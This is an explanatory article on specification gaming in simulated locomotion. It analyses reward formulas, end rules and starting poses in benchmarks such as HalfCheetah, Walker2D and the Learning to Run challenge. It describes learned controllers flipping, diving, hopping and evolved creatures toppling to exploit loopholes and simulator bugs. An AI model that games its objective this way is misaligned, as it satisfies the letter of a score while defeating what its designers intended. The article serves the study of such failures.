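# Simulator exploits and unnatural gaits as evidence of under-specified control tasks

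## What a simulated walking task specifies and what it leaves out

In a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the sliding to a simulator bug. This is one of many cases in which a simulated body learned to move in a way its designer didn't intend.

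Simulated locomotion is a standard exercise in machine learning, robotics and computer animation. A researcher builds a jointed body in a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide, and a learning algorithm searches for joint commands that carry the body forward. The algorithm usually sees no examples of walking. It receives a number after each command and, sometimes over millions of commands, settles on a way of moving that produces a high total. The task is therefore defined only by these numbers and the software, which can leave out much of what the researcher means by "walk".

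### The parts of the task

The policy is the learned rule that turns observations of the body into joint commands. At each step, the policy takes in the joint angles and speeds and outputs one command per motor, the engine advances the simulation by a fraction of a second, and a formula computes a reward from the result. An episode is the series of steps that ends when the body falls or time runs out. The sum of its rewards is called the return, which benchmarks report as the score.

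Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, write such a task as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form for a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken in it:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \rho_0, \gamma, T)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (all the positions and speeds the body can have), $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions (the joint commands), and $P$ the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state. The reward is $r$, the distribution of starting states is $\rho_0$, and $T$ is the maximum number of steps. A rule that ends the episode when the body falls has no letter of its own, but it amounts to a transition into a state where nothing earns reward any more. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected value of

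$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Duan and colleagues train with a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ but report undiscounted returns, so the training objective differs slightly from the score. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Those 100 steps last five seconds for one of the standard bodies and 0.8 seconds for another, so the same setting discounts future rewards much faster in simulated time for the second body.

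For a simulated body, $P$ is the physics engine, so the policy is trained on the engine's approximation of Newton's laws. If the engine lets a foot sink into the floor and then flings it out, that motion is a transition of the task, just as an ordinary footstep is. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count the training environment as part of the task specification, and they describe the sliding robot's task as misspecified through wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. From here on, "task specification" is used in the same broad sense, to mean everything that fixes what an agent is trained to do, including the reward, the simulator, the start states, the end rules, the form of the joint commands and the time limit.

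Physical details can sit in a specification for years without anyone having chosen them. Walker2D, a two-legged benchmark body, had a friction value of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right through three versions of the software. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* records the correction to 1.9 on both feet in version 5, and adds that the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move. Anyone who trained a walker on the earlier versions was asking for a gait that suited one slippery foot. (A limp would have been a perfectly good answer.)

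A policy trains on the reward in the code, which can also differ from the formula in the manual. Walker2D's earlier code gave a bonus for staying upright on every step, even after the body had fallen. In version 4 of Humanoid, a benchmark body with arms and legs, a bug kept the penalty for hard contacts at zero, according to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*.

Researchers who work on benchmarks inherit such details along with the name of the body. Animators start from the other end, with a movement they want, and have to turn it into an environment themselves. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, list eight decisions that come up on the way:

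- the starting states
- what the policy observes
- how often it issues commands
- when an episode ends
- whether the task gets harder during training
- whether commands are torques or target angles
- the size of any bonus for not falling
- the limits on torque

Only one of the eight, the bonus, is a term in the reward.

### The standard bodies and engines

Much of the evidence on odd gaits comes from five simulated bodies. OpenAI's Gym library introduced them as a set in 2016, and its successor, Gymnasium, now includes them. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, and *Gymnasium* (2024) describes its design. The figures below are the current defaults in the Walker2D and Humanoid documentation and in Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper* and *Ant*. All five bodies have a time limit of 1,000 steps.

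| Body | Build | Joint commands | Seconds per step | Bonus per step for not falling | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | flat, two legs, torso and head | 6 | 0.05 | none | nothing |
| Hopper | flat, one leg | 3 | 0.008 | 1 | torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 radians (about 11°) |
| Walker2D | flat, two legs | 6 | 0.008 | 1 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted by more than 1 radian (about 57°) |
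| Ant | three-dimensional, four legs | 8 | 0.05 | 1 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | three-dimensional, arms and legs | 17 | 0.015 | 5 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |

"Flat" means that the body moves in a vertical plane and cannot fall sideways. Hopper, Walker2D and Ant also end an episode when numbers in the simulation go out of range, which catches simulations that have become unstable. The models are less like living things than their names suggest. Ant, for example, is 75 cm tall and weighs about 911 grams. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the models to around 2012 and says they are not realistic compared with actual robots.

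Three physics engines come up often. MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, runs the Gymnasium versions of these bodies. DeepMind bought it in 2021 and released its source code in 2022. Reda and colleagues used a parallel set of the same bodies that runs on Bullet. Box2D is an open-source engine for two-dimensional scenes. Duan and colleagues used it for their simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and used MuJoCo for locomotion because it models contacts better.

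Tasks with the same name can differ. The Bullet bodies generally lose reward for needless collisions and for pushing joints to their limits, while MuJoCo's HalfCheetah has no such penalties. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* states that exact behaviour shifts slightly even between releases of the MuJoCo engine, because the order of the arithmetic changes.

### Two ways to search for a high score

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search both look for policies with a high return. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, randomly varies the commands during an episode, then adjusts the policy so that commands followed by higher returns become more likely. Evolutionary methods instead vary the policy itself. The cross-entropy method, for instance, makes many randomly altered copies of a policy's parameters, runs each copy, keeps the fraction with the highest returns and centres the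 next batch on them. Evolutionary researchers tend to call the return "fitness".

Duan and colleagues tested evolutionary and gradient-based methods on the same simulated bodies. On an older version of HalfCheetah, the two evolutionary methods averaged returns of 330 and 441 over training. DDPG, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, averaged 2,149, but two other gradient-based methods stayed below 40, so neither family was consistently better. The task ranked motions from worst to best in the same way for every method, and the methods differed in how far up that ranking they got.

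A weak method can hide a flaw in the task. Krakovna and colleagues argue that in reinforcement learning, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution quite unlike the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted.

### HalfCheetah's reward, term by term

HalfCheetah has the barest reward of the five bodies, which makes it the easiest to inspect. Its documentation gives the goal as making the cheetah run forward as fast as possible. The reward for one step is

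$$r = 1 \times \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{0.05} \;-\; 0.1 \times \sum_{i=1}^{6} a_i^2 .$$

The first term is forward speed in metres per second, which is the change in the body's horizontal position $x$ divided by the 0.05 seconds between commands (five engine time steps of 0.01 seconds each). The second term penalizes large commands. Each $a_i$ sets the torque at one joint and lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty is at most 0.6 per command. An episode always lasts 1,000 commands, or 50 simulated seconds.

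Adding up the whole episode makes the request plainer still. Each position enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything between the first and the last cancels:

$$\text{return} = 20 \times (\text{net distance in metres}) \;-\; 0.1 \times (\text{sum of all squared commands}).$$

A body that drives every joint at full torque for the entire episode pays 600 points, the worth of 30 metres, or 0.6 metres per second. That is cheap at the speeds this benchmark expects. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a library that runs many simulations in parallel, lists a reward threshold of 4,800 for HalfCheetah, and a body reaches it by covering between 240 and 270 metres, depending on how hard it pushes. (With a discount the cancellation is no longer exact, and early progress earns somewhat more than late progress.)

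Much of what people mean by running has no term in this formula.

The cheetah task does not specify which way up the body should be. The policy observes the torso's angle and height, but neither affects the reward, and the episode does not end if the cheetah turns over.

The reward does not depend on which body parts touch the ground, so moving on the shins, back or head is as good as moving on the feet. The Ant and Humanoid rewards do include a small penalty for hard contacts.

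The control penalty does not depend on whether joint commands are smooth. A command that stays at 1 is penalized 0.1 per step, the same as one that flips between 1 and −1 on every step.

The penalty on squared commands depends on torque but not on joint speed, so it does not measure mechanical energy use. Mechanical power is torque times joint speed. A motor that holds a joint still does no mechanical work but still incurs the penalty, and a fast-moving joint incurs no more than a slow one at the same torque.

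Tasks for other bodies add survival bonuses and height limits, which rule out some of these motions, but the reward still doesn't specify the kind of gait. The Farama Foundation describes Hopper's goal as hopping and Walker2D's as walking, yet the two rewards have the same terms and weights. It describes Humanoid's goal as running in its overview of the MuJoCo bodies, and as walking forward as fast as possible on the Humanoid page. The reward is compatible with either.

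### Under-specified and misspecified tasks

The intended motion is the movement the designer had in mind, whether or not the specification states it. For HalfCheetah, this is presumably an upright run, judging by the name and documentation. A task is under-specified when several motions satisfy its specification equally well but only some are intended. It is misspecified when an unintended motion scores higher than the intended one under its specification.

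Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between an under-specified task and a misspecified one. Suppose the cheetah's best upright run reaches 5 metres per second with an average control penalty of 0.3 per step. Over 1,000 steps, its return is 1,000 × (5 − 0.3) = 4,700. If the cheetah can scramble on its back at the same speed and with the same penalty, the return is also 4,700. The task is then under-specified, and which motion a researcher gets depends on chance in the search. If the scramble instead reaches 5.5 metres per second at full torque, with a penalty of 0.6 per step, its return is 1,000 × (5.5 − 0.6) = 4,900. The task is then misspecified, and a better search is more likely to produce the wrong motion.

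The two cases also need different remedies. A penalty of 0.1 per step for being upside down would break the tie in favour of the upright run. In the second case, the scramble would still score higher, by 4,800 to 4,700, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.2 per step for the upright run to score higher.

The reward formula is the same in both cases. Only the speed the body can reach on its back differs, and that depends on the body and the physics engine. So nobody can tell from the reward alone whether a task is under-specified or misspecified. An error in the contact forces that added half a metre per second to a slide could turn an under-specified task into a misspecified one.

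Exact ties are rare in practice, so "equally well" needs a tolerance. The natural one is the spread between repeated training runs, which can be wide. Duan and colleagues' runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah had an average return of 2,149 with a standard deviation of 703 across five random seeds, so a difference of 200 points between two gaits would be well within the spread.

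## Rewarding forward speed or height: flips, hops and back-sliding

The upside-down cheetah in that invented example has a real counterpart in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), an essay on the field's failures. It includes a video of HalfCheetah trained with Normalized Advantage Function, a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands. The body flips over and then moves forward on its back. Irpan calls this very dumb, but adds that it looks dumb only to an onlooker, who sees the whole body and already knows that running on one's feet works better. The algorithm receives a list of numbers describing the body and a positive reward.

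### HalfCheetah on its back

Irpan offers a guess at how the policy learned to slide on its back. At first the commands are random. Some of them tip the body forward, which scores more than standing still, and the algorithm makes those commands more likely until the cheetah falls forward every time. A large burst of force then turns the fall into a backflip and earns slightly more, so the algorithm reinforces the backflip too. The cheetah now spends nearly the whole episode on its back. It could improve by learning either to right itself and run or to push itself along where it lies, and Irpan guesses that the second is easier.

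He didn't trace this sequence in training records, but the reward formula makes each stage plausible. The cheetah receives 20 points per metre of forward travel, so moving 3 cm offsets the penalty for one command at full torque on all six joints. A fall that carries the body half a metre forward adds 10 points, while a motionless cheetah receives none. Five full-torque commands in quick succession subtract 3 points, and a flip that moves the cheetah 20 cm further forward adds 4.

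In the last stage, the policy stops improving in the direction its designer wanted. Suppose the cheetah moves at 1 metre per second on its back and needs two seconds, or 40 steps, to right itself. It would lose about 40 points in that time, and an upright run at 5 metres per second would make up the loss in another 10 steps. Turning over would therefore raise the return of a policy that could already run, but this one has only practised on its back and would probably fall again once upright. Small changes to the policy lower the return even though a much better motion exists, which researchers call a local optimum.

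Irpan treats the video as an example of a local optimum, a problem he considers much more common than rewards that favour the wrong behaviour. This implies that the inverted gait scored less than a proper run would have, but he gives no return to confirm it. Running upright also carries a risk. *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on how reinforcement learning algorithms explore, reports that a cheetah running too fast may fall, so the return drops suddenly close to the optimum. A cheetah on its back has already fallen, so moving faster may put less of its return at risk.

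### What a return says about speed

If Irpan had given a return, it would have revealed the cheetah's speed almost exactly. Over 1,000 steps the return $R$ is 1,000 times the mean forward speed minus the total control penalty $C$, which cannot exceed 600. The mean speed is therefore

$$\bar v = \frac{R + C}{1000}\ \text{metres per second}, \qquad 0 \le C \le 600.$$

A return of 15,000 corresponds to a mean speed between 15.0 and 15.6 metres per second, or 750 to 780 metres in 50 seconds. The mean includes the start from near rest, so the top speed is somewhat higher. The conversion also depends on episode length. Version 1 of the task raised the limit to 1,000 steps, according to the Farama Foundation's version history, so the cheetah had to run faster to earn the same return in the original version.

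At 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour, HalfCheetah would be moving nearly four times as fast as the MIT Mini Cheetah, a real four-legged robot. Margolis, Yang and colleagues trained a controller for that robot in simulation and report sustained speeds of up to 3.9 metres per second, which they describe as record agility for the machine. Living cheetahs sprint faster than 15 metres per second, so the figure isn't absurd for a legged body, but it looks stranger given the control rate. HalfCheetah receives a new command only 20 times a second, so at that speed it covers 75 cm between commands. A foot could land, push and leave the ground again before the policy could react.

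That is a good reason to look closely at the motion, but it doesn't prove that the motion is invalid, since the engine may be correctly simulating an implausibly strong body. Speed also doesn't measure posture, though a researcher could easily compute the share of steps spent upright from the torso angle and report it next to the return.

### The Learning to Run challenge

These unnatural gaits might be due to the simulated body. HalfCheetah has idealized motors in its joints, and a body with muscles might move more like an animal. In *Learning to Run challenge*, Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018) note that successful policies for the Gym bodies typically have unnatural gaits. They expected biologically accurate muscles to give more realistic results in the competition they organised in 2017 at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. The competition drew 442 teams and 2,154 submissions.

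The competitors had to control a simplified human skeleton in OpenSim, an open-source program for simulating muscles and bones. The skeleton had seven rigid parts, with three in each leg and one for the pelvis, torso and head together. It had no arms and moved in a vertical plane. Eighteen muscles, nine in each leg, drove the hips, knees and ankles. Each muscle's force depended on its length, speed and level of activation, and activation lagged behind the command, as it does in a living muscle. The policy sent 18 commands every hundredth of a second. Soft balls fixed to the ground served as obstacles, and in some runs the skeleton had a weakened psoas, a muscle that swings the leg forward.

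The score after $T$ seconds was

$$X(T) - \lambda \int_0^T \sqrt{L(t)}\; dt .$$

$X(T)$ is the forward position of the pelvis in metres, and $L(t)$ is the sum of the squared forces in the ligaments, which the model represented as springs that resist extreme joint angles. The run ended after 10 seconds or as soon as the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres.

The second term was supposed to discourage gaits that would injure a real runner. The organisers set its weight, $\lambda$, at $10^{-7}$, and acknowledge that an initial mistake made it far smaller than they intended. The strongest muscle in the model could produce about 9,600 newtons. A ligament force of that size, held for the full 10 seconds, would have reduced the runner's score by about one centimetre, so in practice the competition scored only distance.

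*Our NIPS 2017 Learning to Run approach* (Stelmaszczyk, 2017), an account by a competitor who finished 22nd, reports that the winning team, NNAISENSE, covered 45.96 metres in the final round. NNAISENSE therefore averaged 4.6 metres per second from a standing start. USTC-IMCL had won the first round with 44.61 metres. The organisers' baseline policy scored 20.08.

#### Hopping, pigeon jumps and dives

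Computer Vision News (2018) reports that the early leaders in the competition mostly used TRPO, a gradient-based method, and that in many cases their policies got stuck in local optima and hopped or moved in other unusual ways instead of running. *Learning to run*, a blog post by the company deepsense.ai, describes how the team's skeleton, nicknamed Stephen, first fell both forward and backward, then only forward, and then began to jump or take a first step. This is similar to the start of the sequence Irpan guessed for HalfCheetah. Stephen became a decent jumper that stayed upright and moved quickly, but the team considered jumping sub-optimal and introduced a curriculum, a series of training stages, to get it to run.

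Stelmaszczyk and his teammate had a worse version of the same problem, with many training runs stuck in something like jumping on the spot. A small reward for every step survived helped the skeleton out of it and into a first stride. They later added a reward term to keep the pelvis behind the head, because their models wobbled their heads back and forth instead of leaning into the run, and a penalty for straight legs. Both terms describe parts of running that distance leaves out. At one point the team also tried to produce a hopper on purpose, by copying the commands for the right leg to the left. The result coped badly with the obstacles. A rival's skeleton had converged on a good hop without any such restriction, and Stelmaszczyk calls it a "quite good local maximum". (A competitor is paid in metres, and a kangaroo is a perfectly respectable way to earn them.)

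*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that met the letter of their objectives, has an entry for the challenge that names hopping, "pigeon jumps" and diving but leaves their description to a video. The scoring rule explains why a dive could raise the score. A fall ended the run but carried no penalty, so the skeleton kept whatever distance its pelvis had reached. Suppose it loses its balance with the pelvis 30 cm above the limit. Free fall through 30 cm takes about a quarter of a second, and at 4 metres per second the pelvis travels another metre in that time. A skeleton that crumples on the spot gains none of this distance, so diving forward scores best once a fall is unavoidable. For a beginner that covers two metres before falling, the dive adds another 50%. A good runner would lose far more distance by ending its run early, so a dive helps it only in the last fraction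 of a second, when there is no time for another stride.

The highest-placed entries ran, so hopping was not the best motion anyone found for this score. The same cannot be said of the inverted cheetah's motion. The comparison between hoppers and runners is rough, because they came from different teams that used different methods and very different amounts of computing.

#### How human the best runners were

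The organisers reran the submitted controllers on flat ground at full muscle strength and averaged each one's gait cycles (from one foot strike to the next by the same foot) over the last five seconds. They compared the joint angles with measurements from 20 people running at 4 metres per second. The movements partly matched. At all levels of score, the joints straightened through the first 40% of the cycle as the leg pushed off, then bent to lift the foot clear of the ground.

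The simulated hips, however, swung through a wider range than human hips. The knee was too bent when the foot landed, and it reached its greatest bend about 80% of the way through the gait cycle, compared with about 65% in human runners. Kidziński and colleagues suggest that the flat model had to lift its leg higher because it could not swing it outward to clear the ground, that the reward had no term for energy, and that better solutions probably existed but had not been found. The study can't separate these explanations because the organisers didn't vary them one at a time. It does show that muscles alone were not enough to make the gait fully human, even for the skeletons that scored best.

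### From distance to a requested speed

For the next edition, in 2018, the organisers changed both the body and the score. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, describe a skeleton that moved in three dimensions, with hips that could swing sideways and a prosthesis in place of the right shin and foot. It had 19 muscles. The first round asked for a steady 3 metres per second. In the second round, the requested speed and direction changed about three times in each run, and the reward for one step was

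$$10 - |v_x - w_x|^2 - |v_z - w_z|^2 - 0.001 \sum_{i=1}^{19} a_i^2 ,$$

where $v$ is the velocity of the pelvis, $w$ the requested velocity, and $a_i$ the activation of muscle $i$. A skeleton that went faster than requested now lost points, which removed the incentive to throw itself forward. A fall also became expensive, since every remaining step would have been worth up to 10 points.

The last term, which the organisers added to keep the movement natural, was again tiny. Activation lies between 0 and 1, so a skeleton with every muscle fully tensed throughout the run would lose 0.019 points per step, or 19 points out of 10,000. A speed error of 0.14 metres per second loses the same amount. The winning team scored 9,981 and the runner-up 9,950, so the runner-up could not have closed the gap even with zero muscle activation.

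When the winning team, Firework, trained a skeleton from scratch to hold one particular speed under this score, it walked sideways like a crab, bumped along, or dragged a leg. The team found these gaits unnatural but "nearly indistinguishable in the rewards". The task was under-specified because many gaits could reach a modest speed and earn almost the same reward, whereas rewarding distance had favoured whichever gait went furthest. The team says the problem was especially bad at low speeds, around 1.25 metres per second. However, the odd gaits were much less stable, so the contest's repeated changes of speed and direction helped to discourage them where the effort penalty was too weak.

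Better muscle models and algorithms have not solved the problem when the goal is speed alone. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023) reports walking close to human measurements from policies trained without demonstrations of human walking, using a reward that included a term for muscle effort. When the researchers ran their models at maximum speed, they again saw hopping instead of running, and one model swung its torso strongly from side to side. They suggest that adding arms, or a reward for keeping the head steady, might reduce these artifacts.

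### Krcah's jumping creatures

In all these cases the designer fixed the body and the algorithm could change only how it moved. Peter Krcah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, let evolutionary search choose the body as well. He evolved creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes to which Krcah contributed, describes what happened under two definitions of "high".

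Krcah first scored a creature by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached during the test:

$$F_1 = \max_t\, z_{\text{cg}}(t).$$

This mostly worked. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But occasionally the search produced a tall, rigid tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was high from the start and the formula has no term for leaving the ground or even moving.

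For the next experiments Krcah picked out the block that was closest to the ground at the start, $b_0$, and scored the greatest height that this block reached:

$$F_2 = \max_t\, z_{b_0}(t).$$

A motionless tower gets almost nothing on this measure, so the new rule closed the old loophole. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before, and they were also extremely tall. When Krcah watched them, he saw them somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block used for scoring, up through the air.

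The size of the improvement comes from the geometry. A jumper has to lift its whole weight, so its score depends on how hard it can push. A pole that turns upside down raises its foot by roughly its own length, and its heavy head supplies most of the energy as it falls. The search could therefore raise the score by lengthening the pole, which is much simpler than producing a stronger jump. Lengthening the body is not possible where the body is fixed, as with HalfCheetah or the running skeleton.

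Both of Krcah's rules track one chosen point, and a creature can raise one point without jumping. A measure closer to the ordinary meaning of the word would take the lowest block at each moment, whichever block that is, and score the greatest height it reaches:

$$F_3 = \max_t\, \min_b\, z_b(t).$$

A creature scores on this measure only while every part of it is off the ground. The tower scores zero, and the somersaulting pole scores only for any small hop its kick produces. But a collision error that threw a creature into the air would still earn a high score.

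## How an episode starts and ends: falling, diving and standing still

A motion's return equals its average reward per step multiplied by the number of steps it lasts, which the rules for ending an episode determine. The starting pose also matters, because a body that starts high up can turn its height into forward movement without any skill. Changing the end rules or the starting pose can therefore change which motion scores best, just as changing the reward formula can, although researchers usually describe these settings as details of the environment rather than as part of the reward.

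### Falling from a tall start

Krcah's somersaulting poles resemble creatures that Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, had evolved earlier. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated block creatures together. Lehman and colleagues recount that he first scored land creatures on their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving forward for longer.

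Suppose a rigid tower of height $h$ topples without its foot slipping. It ends up flat on the ground, with its centre a distance $h/2$ from where it started, so its average speed over a life of $T$ seconds is

$$\bar v = \frac{h}{2T}.$$

A 4-metre tower that falls over moves its centre by 2 metres, an average of 0.2 metres per second over ten seconds. The fall ends within a few seconds, and the tower can lie still for the rest of the episode. Doubling its height doubles its score, so a longer body helps here as it did for Krcah's poles.

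The short trial also favours the tower. A creature that creeps at 0.1 metres per second scores half as much as the tower in a ten-second trial. In a 100-second trial it still scores 0.1, but the tower's score drops to 0.02. The reward formula is the same in both trials, so whether the task is misspecified here depends only on the time limit.

As a remedy, Sims gave each body time to settle before scoring began. A tower that falls during this period has used up its energy before scoring starts, so it scores nothing. In principle, a tower with a wide enough base could stand through the settling period and then push itself over, much as Krcah's poles kicked themselves off the ground. For a later contest between two creatures for a cube, Sims let the bodies settle in advance and also made taller creatures start further back. The video on Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes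 of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

A reinforcement learning algorithm found the same trick more than twenty years later. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let a version of REINFORCE adjust the dimensions of a body together with its policy. One of the bodies was BipedalWalker, a two-legged machine in Box2D that has to carry its head across uneven ground. Ha limited each leg part to within 75% of its original length and width. The algorithm cut all four leg parts to the minimum width and lengthened one upper leg from 34 units to 57.3, close to the maximum of 59.5. The new body hopped as if its legs were springs and scored 359, while the original skipped and scored 347.

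Without the limits, the algorithm usually gave the body longer rear legs early in training, so it tumbled further along the course. One variant produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit.

The rules for ending an episode help to explain why this counted as a solution. A BipedalWalker episode ends when the body touches the ground, when the walker reaches the goal, or after 40 seconds, according to *Recurrent Deterministic Policy Gradient Method for Bipedal Locomotion on Rough Terrain Challenge* (2017). A normal walker that falls loses the reward it could have earned on the rest of the course, but a walker nearly as tall as the course is long loses nothing, because its fall covers the remaining distance. Ha's limits kept the legs too short for this, but they restricted the body rather than changing the task, so such a fall would still have counted as a solution.

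### Narrow and wide starting poses

Sims's towers exploited the energy in a starting pose. A policy can also depend on a particular starting pose, since training only rewards what it does from the poses that occur in training. The standard bodies start in almost the same pose every time. In the Bullet versions, each joint angle starts within 0.1 of zero.

Reda and colleagues widened this range in steps, up to the full range of each joint. They trained policies with TD3, a gradient-based method, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. For each set of starts, they compared policies trained on those same starts with policies trained only on the narrow ones. These are the returns for Walker2D:

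| Share of each joint's range in the test starts | Trained on the same starts | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|
| narrow | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| 60% | 1,497 | 131 |
| 70% | 1,256 | 61 |
| 100% | 585 | 9.8 |

The default bonus for not falling is 1 per step, so a return of 9.8 equals about ten steps of bonus. At 60 commands a second, the walker presumably fell almost at once. Some of the widest starts must be very hard for any policy, because even the policy trained on them reached a return of only 585. At 30%, however, a walker trained on such starts could clearly handle them, and the narrowly trained one still lost about three quarters of its return.

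In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the narrowly trained policy scored 2,118 on the widest starts and the widely trained one scored 2,002. Reda and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah and Ant settle quickly after a fall, so many different starts soon lead to similar states. Ant's narrowly trained policy, however, scored only 1,647, against 3,139 for the widely trained one. HalfCheetah also has no rule that ends an episode after a fall, so it loses some time after a bad start, while Walker2D loses the whole episode.

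These results measure robustness, and a robust gait can still look odd. But starting episodes from a wide range of states removes one kind of under-specification. With a narrow range, a gait that works only from one upright pose gets as much reward as one that could recover from a stumble, so training doesn't favour the second.

### When a fall ends the episode

Adding the same constant $c$ to every step's reward looks harmless. If an episode lasts $N$ steps, the return changes from $R$ to

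$$R' = R + cN.$$

Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step does not change how HalfCheetah policies rank, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps and every policy gains the same amount. Where a fall ends the episode, the number of steps depends on the motion, so the constant rewards the policy for staying up. A survival bonus is a constant of this kind. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns 1,000 points from it, and a Humanoid earns 5,000.

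An invented example shows how the size of the bonus matters. Let the bonus be $b$ per step and the time limit 1,000 steps. A body that stands still earns nothing else, so its return is $1000b$. A body that throws itself forward gains 3 units of reward per step but hits the ground after 40 steps, so its return is $40(3+b)$. The dive beats standing when

$$40(3+b) > 1000b, \quad\text{that is, when } b < 0.125.$$

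A steady walker that gains 1 unit per step earns $1000(1+b)$, which is more than either at any bonus.

| Bonus $b$ | Standing still | Dive | Steady walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 124 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 160 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 320 | 6,000 |

Walking has the highest return in every row, but a learner has to discover it, and early attempts end in falls. Until it learns to walk, the bonus determines which of the two poor solutions has the higher return, and so which one the learner is likely to settle on.

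Discounting makes the dive much more competitive. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the value at the start is about $100b$ for standing, $33.1(3+b)$ for the dive and $100(1+b)$ for the walk. The dive now beats standing for bonuses up to about 1.5. With no bonus, the walk scores more than eight times as high as the dive on the benchmark, but the discounted values that the algorithm maximizes are 100 and 99.3, a difference of less than 1%.

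The discounted values also show how long a beginner must walk before falling for walking to be worth more than diving or standing still. Suppose a learner can walk at full speed but falls after $n$ steps. With no bonus, $n$ must reach about 495 before walking is worth more than diving. With a bonus of 1, walking overtakes the better of diving and standing still at about 108 steps, and with a bonus of 5, at about 179. A medium bonus therefore makes it easiest to progress to walking, at least with these numbers.

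#### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Reda and colleagues trained policies on Walker2D with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They again used TD3 with ten runs per setting, and they set the discount to 0.99. Because a larger bonus would by itself raise the return, they tested all the policies without any bonus.

The default bonus of 1 clearly gave the best results. With no bonus, the walker fell forward, and the researchers concluded that a basic walking gait had become too hard to discover. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. The body, the physics and the reward for moving forward were the same in all three cases.

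The order matches the invented example, though this doesn't prove that the cause is the same. Reda and colleagues treat both failures as local optima. That seems right for the walker that stood still, since a bonus of 5 leaves walking worth more than standing under any discount. The forward fall is harder to classify, because if a good dive is worth nearly as much as a slow walk in the discounted objective, a perfect learner would gain little by walking instead. To settle this, we would need to compare the discounted values, rather than the undiscounted returns, of the dive and of a slow, reliable walk from the same starting poses.

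The experiment also covers only one body and one learning algorithm, and Reda and colleagues warn that other algorithms may respond differently. A bonus of 1 is not a universal setting, because its effect depends on its size relative to the reward for moving, which varies with the units of that reward and how fast the body can go.

#### When falling is the best option

Some rewards are never positive, for example when they only penalize effort or distance from a target. If falling ends the episode, such a reward can make an early fall the best outcome. A clumsy body that loses half a point per step scores −500 over a full 1,000-step episode, but −10 if it falls after 20 steps.

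Ending the episode gives a higher expected total reward whenever the expected remaining reward is negative, because the steps after a fall count as zero. The constant 10 in the 2018 prosthetics reward guarded against this, since without it no step could have scored above zero.

A penalty for falling is another remedy, but it has to be larger than the loss the agent avoids by falling. Several versions of BipedalWalker include one. In *Recurrent Deterministic Policy Gradient Method for Bipedal Locomotion on Rough Terrain Challenge*, the reward is forward speed, with 20 deducted when the walker hits the ground. The paper calls this penalty mild. A walker moving at 1 unit per second makes up for it in 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version that penalizes the walker when its head touches the ground and also rewards it for holding its body steady.

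A heavy penalty can produce the opposite fault. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) includes one team's account of penalizing its runner for falling. The resulting "ultra-cautious agent" always finished its episode but ran much more slowly. Such caution can be optimal under the new reward. Suppose a fast gait covers 40 metres but falls halfway in 30% of runs, for an average of 34 metres, and a slow gait always covers 30. The fast gait scores higher without a penalty, but if each fall subtracts the equivalent of 15 metres, its average drops to 29.5 and the slow gait scores higher. The team wanted a runner that didn't fall, but the size of the penalty also determined how much speed the runner would give up to avoid falling.

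### When time runs out

A time limit ends an episode even if the body is still moving well. Its effect on the motion depends on whether the policy has access to the time remaining and on how the learning algorithm treats the last step.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a tiny problem that shows why the remaining time matters. An agent can wait in one state for no reward, or jump to a second state and gain 1 point. From then on it loses 1 point per step and can't leave. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't see the time can't do this, and its best policy is never to jump.

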